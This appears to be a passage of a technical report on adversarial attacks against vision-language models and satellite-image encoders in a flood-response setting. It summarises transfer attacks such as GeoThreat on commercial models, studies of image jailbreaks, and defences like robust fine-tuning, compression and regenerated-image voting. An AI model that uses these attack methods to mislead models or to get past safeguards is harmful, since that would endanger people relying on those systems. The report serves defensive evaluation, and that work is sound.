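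Published tests of defences often leave out tuning the attack to the defence. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) put altered photographs through six filters meant to remove perturbations, including JPEG compression and a filter that smooths out isolated pixels. The attack's average success rate across six commercial models fell from 85.5% to between 58.7% and 80.3%, depending on the filter. The researchers do not describe tuning the attack to any of the filters, and the success rate might well fall less if an attacker did so.

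### An invented audit of 400 flood scenes

Suppose an auditor takes 400 past flood scenes and perturbs only the optical image in each. The retrieved reports change in 120 scenes. The rescue ranking changes in 48 of those 120 scenes and in no others.

The end-to-end rate is 48 out of 400, or 12%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 15%:

$$0.12\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times0.88}{400}}\approx0.12\pm0.03$$

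This formula assumes that the scenes are independent. If they come from 20 floods, with 20 scenes each, scenes from the same flood share weather and season and may fail together. Even a weak correlation of 0.05 between scenes from the same flood would widen the interval to about 8% to 16%.

The same 48 scenes make up 40% of the 120 in which retrieval changed. That figure is useful to engineers because it means the later stages absorbed three in five of those changes. But quoting it without its denominator would make the risk look more than three times as large. CloudWeb's 57% for Qwen2.5-VL was also a conditional rate.

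An auditor who ran the later stages only on those 120 scenes would also miss any attack that changed the ranking by another route, such as the optical-radar network. In this audit, the ranking never changed in the other 280 scenes, so it probably changes in less than about 1% of similar scenes.

Random changes of equal size alter 10 rankings, or 2.5%. If someone carried out this attack, the ranking would change 12% of the time, so the attacker gains 9.5 percentage points (95% interval roughly 6 to 13) by computing the change instead of adding noise. The agency should also look into the 10 rankings, since ordinary sensor noise might alter them when nobody is attacking.

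Some changes in the ranking do no harm. If two villages at the bottom of the list swap places, the boats still go to the same villages. The auditor should therefore also count the scenes in which a village drops below the point where the boats run out.

Now suppose the agency adds a check that rejects optical images that contradict the radar. The auditor repeats the original attack, which now alters 8 rankings instead of 48. The auditor then redesigns the attack to avoid contradicting the radar, and the new version alters 36. The check has therefore cut the share of rankings altered from 12% to 9% against an attacker who knows about it, although the first retest gave 2%.

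### Attacks on closed models

The makers of commercial models keep the weights secret, so an auditor, like an outside attacker, has to build attacks on a surrogate model and transfer them to the target, or query the target repeatedly.

The main evidence on overhead images comes from GeoThreat, an attack that Fu and colleagues built using five public CLIP encoders and published in July 2026. They tested it with a perturbation limit of 16/255 on 500 pairs of images from two collections, UCM and SIRI-WHU. Each pair showed two different types of land. They altered each image to resemble its partner and asked a model to describe the result. A separate language model scored how closely this description matched the first model's description of the partner image, and a score above 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success. None of the unaltered images scored above 0.5.

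The table compares GeoThreat with FOA-Attack, an attack that Jia's team had published in 2025.

| Model | Type | GeoThreat, UCM images altered | GeoThreat, SIRI-WHU images altered | FOA-Attack, average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | General, open | 88.0% | 88.0% | 63.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | General, open | 73.2% | 80.8% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | General, open | 78.6% | 83.0% | 54.1% |
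| GeoChat | Remote sensing, open | 72.0% | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| TeoChat | Remote sensing, open | 70.8% | 72.6% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | General, commercial | 50.0% | 70.6% | 20.0% |

Keeping GPT-5-mini's internals secret may have protected it somewhat, but less against GeoThreat, the newer attack. FOA-Attack succeeded on GPT-5-mini 40% as often as on the three general open models, and GeoThreat succeeded 74% as often. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of secrecy, because some of the open models were unusually easy to attack. LLaVA-1.5 uses a public CLIP image encoder closely related to the surrogate models, and GeoChat is built on LLaVA-1.5.

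Training on overhead images did not make GeoChat and TeoChat safe. They were slightly harder to mislead than the general open models when describing images, but Fu and colleagues found them more vulnerable in a separate classification test.

GeoThreat did not test random noise, but two weaker attacks on the same images succeeded only 1% to 5% of the time, so noise would almost certainly have had little effect. More importantly, the test ended with the description, so it does not show how often a false description would change a later decision.

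In August 2026, Jia and colleagues used ordinary photographs to test an attack on newer commercial models. They built the attack on five public models, three of them versions of CLIP, again with a budget of 16/255. On 1,000 pairs of photographs, the description matched the attacker's target for 56% to 61% of images with three versions of GPT-5.6, 76% with Claude Opus 5 and 81% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The average across these models was 66.7%, compared with 75.0% for the same attack on six slightly older commercial models. Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models resisted the attack somewhat better than their predecessors, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did not.

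The choice of attack mattered much more than the choice of model. Across those six older models, the average success rate was 0.1% for the weakest of the eight attacks tested and 75.0% for the strongest. A supplier who reports that attacks on its closed model nearly always fail may have tried only a weak attack.

All of these success rates also depend on the similarity threshold of 0.5, which Jia and colleagues interpret as meaning that the description shares the target's main subject. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that, at a threshold of 0.9, a similar attack succeeded 3.8% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 12.1% on Claude Opus 4.6. Yet the average similarity on Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.61, close to the 0.64 that Jia and colleagues measured on Claude Opus 4.8, where their success rate at 0.5 was 82%. The higher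 threshold therefore probably accounts for most of the difference in success rates. An attacker would seldom get a precise false description, but could often get a dry field described as some kind of flood.

Versions of the models that reason before answering were no safer at the stricter threshold. Their rates were 15.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.3% for GPT-5.4.

### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

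An earlier study of open models, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), found almost no transfer. The researchers tried to make *image jailbreaks*, which are images that cause a model to comply with harmful requests it should refuse. They optimised each image to work with many different requests and tested more than 40 vision-language models.

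Every attack image worked on the model it was built for, but hardly any worked on another model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. An image built to attack eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on models outside the group.

Attacks transferred only between near-copies of a model. When two models started from identical weights and one trained on some extra data, an attack on one raised the other's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The attacked model itself scored about 87.5%. Further training weakened the effect, and adding a separate training stage for the network that connects the image encoder to the language model removed it. But when the researchers had eight close relatives of the target to work on, they could break most targets almost completely. They reported that a serious effort had mostly failed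 to find transferable jailbreaks, but did not claim that such jailbreaks were impossible.

### Why only some attacks transfer

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on a model's input can transfer to other models, but attacks on its internal representations usually can't. They propose that this is because different models may represent the same thing with different numbers.

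For example, model A represents a field as (2, 1) and subtracts the second number from the first, which gives +1, meaning "dry". Model B stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, as (1, 2), and subtracts the first from the second, so it also gets +1 and agrees with model A on every input.

An attacker who can change A's internal numbers directly adds (−2, 0) to them. This gives (0, 1), so A computes −1, or "flooded". Adding (−2, 0) to B's numbers gives (−1, 2), so B computes +3, a stronger "dry" result than before. If the attacker instead alters the picture until A represents it as (0, 1), B represents the altered picture as (1, 0) and also computes −1, or "flooded".

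Gupta and colleagues proved a more general version for two models that compute the same result but whose internal representations differ by a random rotation. If each representation has *H* numbers, an attack on one model's representation has, on average, this fraction of its effect on the other:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For 4,096 numbers, that is about 1.2%, and the effect goes in the wrong direction half the time. The researchers acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation.

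One experiment used ten image classifiers of the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. Attacks on the pixels transferred well between the classifiers, but attacks on their internal layers mostly did not. Among language models, attacks on internal representations failed to transfer between independently developed models, whose representations had an average cosine similarity below 0.05. They did transfer between versions fine-tuned from the same original, where the average similarity was above 0.9.

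In the vision-language models that Gupta and colleagues studied, each model's connecting network converts image features in its own way. A jailbreak image must produce particular values at that network's output, so it behaves much like an attack on internal representations. When the researchers skipped the connecting network and optimised the converted features directly, the attack transferred between models. Their explanation covers only models with such a network, and they warn that their measures of similarity may not be enough to predict transfer.

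GeoThreat probably transfers because the language model only has to describe what the image features indicate, not break a rule as in a jailbreak. Image encoders trained on similar pictures learn to recognise a parking lot from similar patterns, so a change that moves five encoders' embeddings towards a parking lot will often do the same to a sixth. The connecting network does not block the attack, because it was trained to pass on what the encoder recognised.

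This explanation for the differing results is an inference, since none of these teams tried both goals on the same models. The attacks also differ in that each jailbreak image had to work with many requests, while GeoThreat computes a separate change for each picture. Not every attack on a picture's meaning transfers, either. Only 3% of the illusions built on public CLIP models fooled Amazon's Titan before further queries.

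A flood agency should therefore not assume that a closed vision-language model is protected from attack. It can test the model with several surrogates and the strongest recent attack, but the result is only a minimum estimate of the model's vulnerability, because a better attack may appear. GeoThreat's figures are weak evidence about AlphaEarth, which takes a year of images from several sensors instead of one colour picture.

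### What robustness benchmarks measure

Most robustness benchmarks test ordinary disturbances, not attacks, though a supplier may cite a good score on one when asked about attacks. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested geospatial models on six tasks with 12 kinds of disturbance, such as cloud, haze, blur, missing strips and rotation, each at five levels of severity. It used only high-resolution optical images.

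GeoChat's average score for describing images fell only from 41.4 to 39.6 out of 100 when the images were disturbed. GeoThreat nonetheless steered 72% to 75% of GeoChat's descriptions to the attacker's target. GeoRSCLIP shows a similar contrast. With a classifier trained on top, its smaller version's accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 96.0% under ordinary clouds, while CloudWeb's optimised clouds brought weather texts into the same encoder's search results for 43% of queries. The tasks and images differ in both comparisons, but the gaps are too large to dismiss.

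A benchmark averages a model's errors over a fixed list of disturbances, while an attacker searches for the worst change within the budget. A simple calculation shows how different the two can be. Suppose an image has 150,000 values and changing any one of them by the full budget moves a score by 0.00001. If the changes have random signs, their total typically grows only with the square root of the number of values:

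$$\sqrt{150{,}000}\times0.00001\approx0.004$$

If an attacker chooses every sign to push the score the same way, the score changes by 150,000 × 0.00001, or 1.5. That is nearly 400 times the typical change from random signs, even though each value changes by the same amount in both cases. Real encoders respond less evenly, so the actual ratio will vary. Even so, a model can easily withstand random noise and still fail under attack.

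Even for ordinary clouds, how well a model scores depends on which clouds the testers used. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 encoders on nine datasets with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. On the four classification datasets, average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest, which covers the whole image.

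Their main subject was *calibration*, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. At the middle cloud level, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 40 percentage points for encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and 24 points for encoders trained on everyday photographs. Nearly all the models were too confident.

This undermines the common safeguard of sending the least confident results to a person. On clean images, setting aside the least confident 10% raised accuracy on the rest. That gain shrank to almost nothing as the disturbances became more severe, because many of the errors were high-confidence. If the safeguard fails under ordinary cloud, a flood agency has little reason to trust it against an attacker who designs an image to produce a confident error.

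An encoder's rank on clean images did not predict its calibration under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues compared the order of the encoders on clean images with their order at the middle cloud level, using a measure that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.39 for accuracy and 0.07 for calibration. Clean results would therefore have given an agency little help in choosing the encoder whose confidence best matched its accuracy on cloudy images.

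Benchmarks like these are still worth running, since a model that fails under ordinary cloud is unfit for flood mapping even if nobody attacks it. But buyers will find few published results on attacks. Lehmann and colleagues examined 152 papers on geospatial foundation models and found only one model, HyperSIGMA, whose developers had reported testing it against adversarial attacks.

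## Making encoders harder to mislead

Few developers of geospatial models report testing them against attacks, so an agency that wants a robust encoder will probably have to harden one itself. It can retrain the encoder so that small changes to an image move the embedding less, or it can clean each image before encoding it. Both methods target small changes computed to mislead the encoder. They don't help against a well-made forgery of a dry field, because even a perfectly robust encoder would represent it as a dry field.

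### Robust CLIP

*Adversarial fine-tuning* trains a finished model further on images altered to mislead it. An early version for CLIP, called TeCoA, trained the encoder to match each altered image with the text of its correct label. According to the overview *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning with labels makes it hard to preserve CLIP's performance on ordinary images.

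Robust CLIP, a 2024 method also known as FARE, needs no labels. It trains the encoder to give an altered image nearly the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the unaltered one. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\tilde{x}-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\lVert f_\theta(\tilde{x})-f_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

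*x* is the clean image, *x̃* is the altered one, *f*<sub>orig</sub> is CLIP's original encoder and *f<sub>θ</sub>* is the copy in training. At each step, projected gradient descent searches for the image change that moves the embedding farthest, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce that shift. With the usual ten search steps, training takes about eleven times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

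In the earlier example, an attack moved the image of a dry field from (0.10, 0.30, 0.95) to (0.50, 0.10, 0.86), a squared distance of 0.21. Suppose that after fine-tuning, the worst change within the same budget moves it only to (0.15, 0.28, 0.95), a squared distance of 0.003. The image still scores higher with "dry field" (0.28) than with "flooded field" (0.15), so the label stays correct.

Because the new image encoder is trained to match the original embeddings, users can swap it in without changing the text encoder or any programs built on CLIP.

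Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and tested it on 13 other collections, including EuroSAT, a satellite collection with ten classes. Their method, CARE, combines TeCoA and FARE. The table shows the percentage of images each encoder labelled correctly. The number after each method is the budget used in training, and the attacks had a budget of 4/255.

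| Encoder | 13 collections, clean | 13 collections, attacked | EuroSAT, clean | EuroSAT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 62.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 0.5 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1 | 32.4 | 18.3 | 11.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2 | 31.9 | 22.5 | 6.6 |
| CARE, 4/255 | 62.2 | 34.5 | 25.0 | 11.6 |

On average, the stronger version of FARE lost 12 points of accuracy on clean images and gained 32 on attacked ones. On EuroSAT, its accuracy on clean images was less than a third of CLIP's. It scored 11.1% under attack there, about what a model would get by giving every image the same label, so that score may not reflect any robustness.

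The likely reason is that training kept the embeddings close to their original values only for everyday photographs, so the embeddings of satellite images could change. Since FARE needs no labels, an agency could run it on its own archive of satellite images, which might preserve much more of the accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this, but it would take much less computing than training a new model.

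### Calibration across six modalities

The flood system also has encoders for other inputs. In *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025) attacked UniBind, ImageBind and LanguageBind, three models with shared embedding spaces. Between them, the models take photographs, video, sound, thermal images, point clouds (sets of points in three dimensions) and data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness.

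Attacks can defeat encoders for several kinds of input, not only photographs. At a budget of 2/255, UniBind's accuracy on point clouds fell from 71.8% to zero, and it lost 95% of its accuracy on ImageNet photographs and 89% on sounds. Liao and colleagues concluded that non-visual inputs were especially weak. That is clearly true of point clouds, but accuracy on photographs fell by a larger share than accuracy on sounds, so the figures don't support a general ranking.

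Their defence leaves the encoder unchanged and adds a small network after it for each modality. This network first learns to copy clean embeddings, then to correct the embeddings of attacked inputs. The trained part makes up less than 1% of the model's parameters. The table shows UniBind's accuracy in per cent before and after the version of this training that uses class labels, with attacks at 8/255.

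| Input | Clean, before | Attacked, before | Clean, after | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 82.9 | 0.3 | 63.8 | 4.7 |
| Video (MSR-VTT) | 34.7 | 13.7 | 62.9 | 61.5 |
| Event camera | 12.7 | 2.7 | 14.1 | 10.8 |
| Point clouds | 71.8 | 0.0 | 31.0 | 61.5 |
| Thermal images | 72.9 | 0.2 | 74.5 | 98.6 |
| Sounds | 70.6 | 1.5 | 40.1 | 48.3 |

Something is wrong in three of the last four rows, where the defended model did better on attacked inputs than on clean ones. On thermal images, its accuracy rose with the strength of the attack, from 93.0% at 2/255 to 98.6% at 8/255. An attacker who targets the defended model can always leave an input unchanged, so a proper attack should never raise accuracy, and allowing larger changes to the input should never help the defender.

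The thermal images have only two classes, person and background, so the added network may have learned to recognise an attack and reverse the answer. Without the defence, UniBind gave the wrong answer for 99.8% of the attacked images at 8/255. Reversing every answer would make it right 99.8% of the time, close to the 98.6% that Liao and colleagues measured with the defence. At 2/255, the same calculation gives 91.1%, and they measured 93.0%.

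The attacks were therefore probably computed against the original encoder alone, without accounting for the added network. An attacker who knew about that network could exploit its tendency to reverse answers. The result for photographs is more believable but poor. The defence lowered clean accuracy by 19 points and raised accuracy under attack by about four.

### Moving away from CLIP's embedding space

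FARE makes an encoder easy to swap in because it keeps the new embeddings close to CLIP's. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue that this closeness also limits how robust the encoder can become. They used public encoders whose developers had trained them to resist attacks, using a very large collection of web images and captions, without requiring them to match CLIP. They then trained the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 to work with each encoder.

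Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) had already argued for this kind of training from scratch in *Double Visual Defense*. They reported robustness gains over earlier methods of about 20% on ImageNet and 30% in captioning.

The table shows Malik and colleagues' results under their strongest attack, in which the attacker had full access to the model and a budget of 8/255. Caption scores measure agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100. The other scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

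| Image encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Trained against attacks on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| Trained against attacks on web images and captions | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| The same, with LLaVA also trained on attacked images | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

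The web-trained encoder did better than FARE on every measure, including clean images. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the requirement to match CLIP's embeddings, because the web-trained encoder also learned from far more data. The encoder trained only on ImageNet didn't have to match CLIP either, and it did worse than FARE. Malik and colleagues call large-scale training on images and text the critical factor. Isolating the effect of the requirement would take two encoders trained on the same data, one with it and one without.

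The choice of attack mattered here too. Under a simpler one with the same budget, FARE's caption score was 39.0 instead of 13.0.

Training the language model on attacked images helped only when the encoder was already robust. When Malik and colleagues tried it with the original CLIP encoder, the caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the scores under the strongest attack still fell to zero. With the robust encoder, training only the language model and the network connecting it to the encoder gave the best results.

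Changing the embedding space makes every stored embedding unusable with the new encoder, and users have to retrain whatever they built on the old embeddings. None of these scores account for that disruption. It may be acceptable for a vision-language model on one agency's servers, but FARE's weaker protection could be more realistic for a published archive with trillions of embeddings and many outside users.

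### JPEG compression and consistency checks

Cleaning the input takes less work than retraining the model. JPEG compression, for instance, divides an image into eight-by-eight-pixel blocks and discards much of the fine variation within each. People hardly notice the loss, but a perturbation often depends on that variation.

In their study of adversarial illusions, Zhang and colleagues applied JPEG compression to each altered image before encoding it. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. They then added a smooth approximation of JPEG to the attack so that projected gradient descent could account for the compression. With compression, the new illusions succeeded 88% of the time on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP. Without it, they succeeded 72% and 98% of the time, so an attacker doesn't need to know whether the defender uses JPEG.

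Zhang and colleagues also tested a consistency check, which compares an image's embedding with those of slightly altered copies, such as blurred, flipped or recoloured ones. In ImageBind, the average similarity was 0.88 for genuine images and 0.37 for ordinary illusions, a difference that is easy to detect. The average for JPEG-resistant illusions was 0.78, and the researchers concluded that these illusions defeated this check too.

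That conclusion may be slightly too strong. If the scores follow bell curves with the published spreads, a threshold of 0.80 would catch about 59% of the JPEG-resistant illusions on ImageBind and 87% on AudioCLIP. It would also flag about 12% and 6% of genuine images, far too many for an agency that processes thousands of tiles a day. These illusions were designed to survive compression, and ones optimised to evade the check would presumably be harder to catch.

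Some filters work better than others. *AGC* (2026) reports that certain simple image transformations, applied without retraining, protect CLIP better than the strongest earlier defences of this type. When Malik and colleagues added random noise to images before a standard LLaVA model processed them, its scores under attack rose from nearly zero to about the level of robust models, with little effect on clean images. Warning the model in the prompt that an image might be altered barely helped.

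Malik and colleagues tested the noise against an attacker who knew about it and averaged over several noisy copies of the image at each step. The protection held, but they say it does not extend to attackers with full access who adapt to the whole defence.

### A vote among regenerated images

In *Breaking the Illusion* (November 2025), Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues proposed a more elaborate way to clean images. They pass each image through a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses it into a short code and then rebuilds it. Random noise in the code makes each rebuilt version slightly different. The system produces ten versions, runs each through the encoder and the later task, and takes the most common answer.

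They tested this on illusions made for ImageBind. An image generator made a new picture from each embedding, and a classifier labeled each picture's subject. The table gives the percentage of pictures with each label.

| Defence | Clean image, true label | Altered image, true label | Altered image, attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 0 | 62 |
| JPEG | 37 | 25 | 0 |
| Random shifts and rotations | 36 | 32 | 0 |
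| VAE, one version | 43 | 22 | 0 |
| VAE, vote among ten | 46 | 43 | 0 |

All four defences stopped the attacker from getting the chosen label, but the vote restored the true label clearly more often than the others. A single pass through the VAE did no better than JPEG, so most of the gain came from voting. Akbarian and colleagues did not test a vote among ten randomly shifted copies, which might do as well. They report that the VAE takes under 2% of the whole system's running time, but the vote also requires ten runs of the encoder and the later task.

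These illusions were made without knowledge of the defence, so the table gives little evidence about how it would perform against an adaptive attack. Akbarian and colleagues separately tested an attacker who optimised the image through the VAE. After 3,000 steps, none of the attacks had reached a similarity of 0.8 with the target, which was the threshold for success, and most were below 0.19. Without the defence, attacks usually reached 0.8 in fewer than 1,000 steps.

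This is encouraging but does not establish that the defence withstands an adaptive attacker. The paper attributes the attack's failure partly to the VAE disrupting the gradients, the calculations that show the attacker which way to change each pixel. If so, a harmful change may still exist, and the attacker needs a better way to find it. A standard way around disrupted gradients is to average them over many random versions, but the paper reports no such test. Its review of earlier work describes the setting as one in which the attacker cannot optimise through the VAE.

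JPEG compression also looked strong until Zhang and colleagues designed an attack specifically for it. *LightPure* (2024) notes that one earlier family of cleaning methods was usually less effective than adversarial training, particularly when the attacker knew the defence.

### What cleaning can erase from a satellite image

A dog in a photograph is still recognisable after some blurring, but blurring or compression can erase small features in satellite images. In an image with 10-metre pixels, a road may be one pixel wide and a JPEG block covers 80 metres by 80, so heavy compression could remove the gap where a bridge has collapsed. With 30-centimetre pixels, a rescue boat is more likely to remain visible after mild compression, but a person on a roof is only a pixel or two across.

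Cleaning can also change the relation between spectral bands. A common test for water subtracts near-infrared brightness from green brightness and divides the difference by their sum. A positive result suggests water. Suppose muddy floodwater reflects 6% of green light and 5% of near-infrared. The result is 0.09, so the test detects water. If cleaning raises the near-infrared value to 7%, the result falls to −0.08 and the test misses the flood. Cleaners made for photographs usually handle only three colours, and an agency that ran them on three bands at a time could easily introduce such errors.

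Stronger cleaners, such as diffusion models, carry a greater risk of changing what an image shows. They add noise to the image and then rebuild it step by step. *DBLP* (2025) describes existing versions as slow and prone to losing detail, and cautions that too many steps can destroy the image's content. The method in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) is designed to keep the shapes of objects, discard pixel-level detail and then generate new detail. On a flood tile, the new detail could show an intact road where the original showed a broken one, particularly if the generator was trained mostly on images of dry land.

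### Tests on remote-sensing models

No published study appears to have tested either type of defence on a vision-language model made for overhead images. Fu and colleagues attacked GeoChat and TeoChat but tested no defences. Their attack shuffles blocks of the image at random before each step, which may help it survive defences that shift or crop the image.

The closest evidence comes from retrieval. Han and colleagues tried cleaning their CloudWeb images with JPEG compression, resizing and mild blur, but weather texts still reached the top five results for 37% to 43% of queries. With heavy JPEG compression the figure was 43.14%, about the same as without cleaning. The painted clouds are broad and smooth, and these methods mainly remove fine detail. Han and colleagues also cite a 2024 study that tested cleaning methods against cloud-like attacks, but on a detector of prominent objects rather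 than a model that combines images and text.

Perturbations designed to hide where a photograph was taken can survive compression too. *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* (2025) reports that lowering JPEG quality from 95 to 75 had virtually no effect on the protection, and that even a quality of 50 weakened it only slightly. An agency should therefore not count on a website's compression to remove these perturbations from the pictures residents send.

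Image defences also leave the other inputs exposed. FARE and TeCoA change only the image encoder, while *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP needs a robust text encoder as well. The flood system's radar encoder would need its own training on attacked radar data. Cleaning would do little for false coordinates, because the location of another village is an ordinary input.

### Choosing a defence

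The choice of defense depends first on access to the encoder. An agency that runs its own encoder can both clean the images and retrain the encoder. Someone who uses a commercial vision-language model can clean the images but can't retrain the encoder. Someone who downloads finished embeddings can do neither and has to ask the producer what protection was in place when it computed them.

It then has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up. Let *c* be the accuracy that a defence loses on clean images and *a* the accuracy that it gains on attacked ones. Average accuracy improves only if the share of attacked images is greater than

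$$\frac{c}{c+a}$$

On the 13 collections, the stronger version of FARE would raise average accuracy only if attackers had altered more than 27% of the images, or 12.0/(12.0 + 32.4). For the web-trained encoder in LLaVA, the threshold is about 9% on questions. For FARE on EuroSAT, it is 80%.

Hardly any agency faces attacks on that scale, but an attacker chooses the tiles that matter most. If one tile in a thousand is altered, FARE is worth using on the 13 collections only if an error on an altered tile does about 370 times as much harm as an ordinary error. For the web-trained encoder, the figure is about 100. Sending boats away from a flooded village might well be that much worse than mislabelling a field. But the agency should first measure *c* on its own clean flood scenes, because the EuroSAT results show that an average from everyday photographs can be badly misleading.

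## Independent checks and limits on what one input can decide

An agency can also limit the damage without changing the encoder, by comparing each input with other evidence and restricting what a single input can trigger. These outside checks can also catch plain forgeries, which even a hardened encoder accepts.

### Agreement inside the embedding space

A system with a shared embedding space already computes how well an image matches a report, but a low score is a poor alarm for this attack because the attacker has raised that score. In the worked example, the altered dry field scored 0.50 with "flooded field" and the genuine flooded field scored 0.30. An alarm set to flag scores below 0.40 would flag the genuine picture and pass the altered one.

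Flagging suspiciously high scores would catch some careless attacks, but an attacker can stop altering the image before its score gets that high. In the ImageBind tests, classification could already fail when the altered images' average score was just below that of genuine pairs. Comparing images with field reports is still worthwhile against people who attack without a model. Someone who pastes dry fields over a flood in an image editor has not computed changes that make the image match the reports, so the comparison may reveal the mismatch.

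### Generated radar

Some models can fill in a missing modality. TerraMind, which IBM and the European Space Agency released in 2025, can generate a radar image from an optical one, and the result may look like a second sensor's view of the same flood.

It isn't one. Let *F* be the event that a village is flooded, *x* the optical image and *g*(*x*) the radar image generated from it. Then

$$P(F\mid x,\,g(x))=P(F\mid x)$$

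The radar image generated from the optical image adds no new information about the village. If a forger has replaced the flood with dry fields, the model will generate radar of dry fields, and the two images will agree. Generated data can still make a model more accurate because it adds patterns learned in training, but the agency should label it as generated and never count it as confirmation.

A generated radar image might still be useful for comparison with the real one. A large difference would suggest that something is wrong with one of the real inputs. But the generator's ordinary mistakes would also cause differences, so the agency would first have to measure how often that happens on clean scenes.

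### What makes a second source independent

A useful check has its own sensor, processing and supply chain. Real radar has its own sensor. However, its processing is not separate if the same network fuses the radar image with the image being checked before anyone compares them, and its supply chain is not separate if both files sit on one server under one administrator's account.

Suppose the optical image and the radar image each mislead the agency about a village 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, both are wrong 0.25% of the time. A 1% chance that an intruder on the shared server replaces both files raises that rate to about 1.25%, and about four fifths of this comes from the server. Adding a third satellite product stored in the same place could not bring the rate below 1%, because the intruder could replace that file too.

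### Ship positions checked against radar

The best-documented independent check comes from ship monitoring. Large ships broadcast their identity and GPS position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Radar satellites detect the same ships without relying on their GPS receivers or AIS transmitters.

In December 2025 the US Coast Guard boarded a tanker called the Skipper. *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026), by the satellite-imagery group SkyTruth, reviews the ship's earlier broadcasts. On 6 July 2025 the radar satellite Sentinel-1 passed over the position that the Skipper was reporting in the Persian Gulf. Its image showed no vessel there, though a ship 333 metres long should have been obvious. Two days later, a tanker-tracking firm placed the Skipper at Iran's Kharg Island.

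Failing to detect a ship in one satellite image is weaker evidence that its reported position is false if the ship is an ordinary one. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) matched 53 billion AIS positions with satellite images from 2017 to 2021. Their radar software detected more than 95% of ships longer than 50 metres and around 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres, but did much worse on smaller ones. They estimated that at most about 2% of the software's detections were false.

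That 2% applies when radar shows a ship that isn't broadcasting. When a ship is broadcasting and radar doesn't show it, the false-alarm rate is the share of real ships that radar misses, which is up to 5% for ships over 50 metres. Suppose 1,000 such ships report positions inside one day's images, and five of those positions are false. The check would flag those five and about 50 ships that reported their true positions. Requiring a second miss on a later pass would cut the 50 to two or three, provided the misses are independent. They may not be in a crowded anchorage, where radar could easily miss the same ship twice.

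The analyst also has to know that the ship should have been in the image. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* estimates whether each ship was in the image from the positions it broadcast before and after the satellite passed. In that study, 516 vessels were almost certainly inside the images and only 16 were in doubt.

The main evidence against four tankers in the Black Sea was their repeated absence from radar images. SkyTruth (2023) found that one of them, the Tivy Gold, was missing from 11 images taken during about five weeks of false broadcasts. A shore antenna provided separate evidence by receiving the ship's signals some 400 miles from its broadcast position, when 99% of the AIS messages that antennas receive come from within 50 nautical miles. Distant reception is not conclusive by itself, because *AIS Data Manipulation in the Illicit Global Oil Trade* (2023),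 which used similar methods, notes that signals can travel much farther in unusual atmospheric conditions.

The radar check has several blind spots:

- **Time.** Each Sentinel-1 satellite repeats its track every 12 days, and a pair covers most coasts about every six. Overlapping tracks shorten the gap in some places, but a false broadcast lasting two days can fall between passes. Processing adds more delay: Global Fishing Watch's *Vessel Detections Dataset from Sentinel-1 SAR* runs five days behind, and the optical dataset *Vessel detections from Sentinel 2* (2026) runs 14 days behind.
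- **Place.** Paolo and colleagues excluded the first kilometre from shore and areas with much sea ice, and Sentinel-1 does not cover most of the open ocean.
- **Size and material.** Small wooden or fibreglass boats often escape radar. Optical images catch more of them, but only in daylight and under clear skies.
- **Crowding.** Detection gets worse when ships lie less than a kilometre apart, and a false position may happen to coincide with some other ship.

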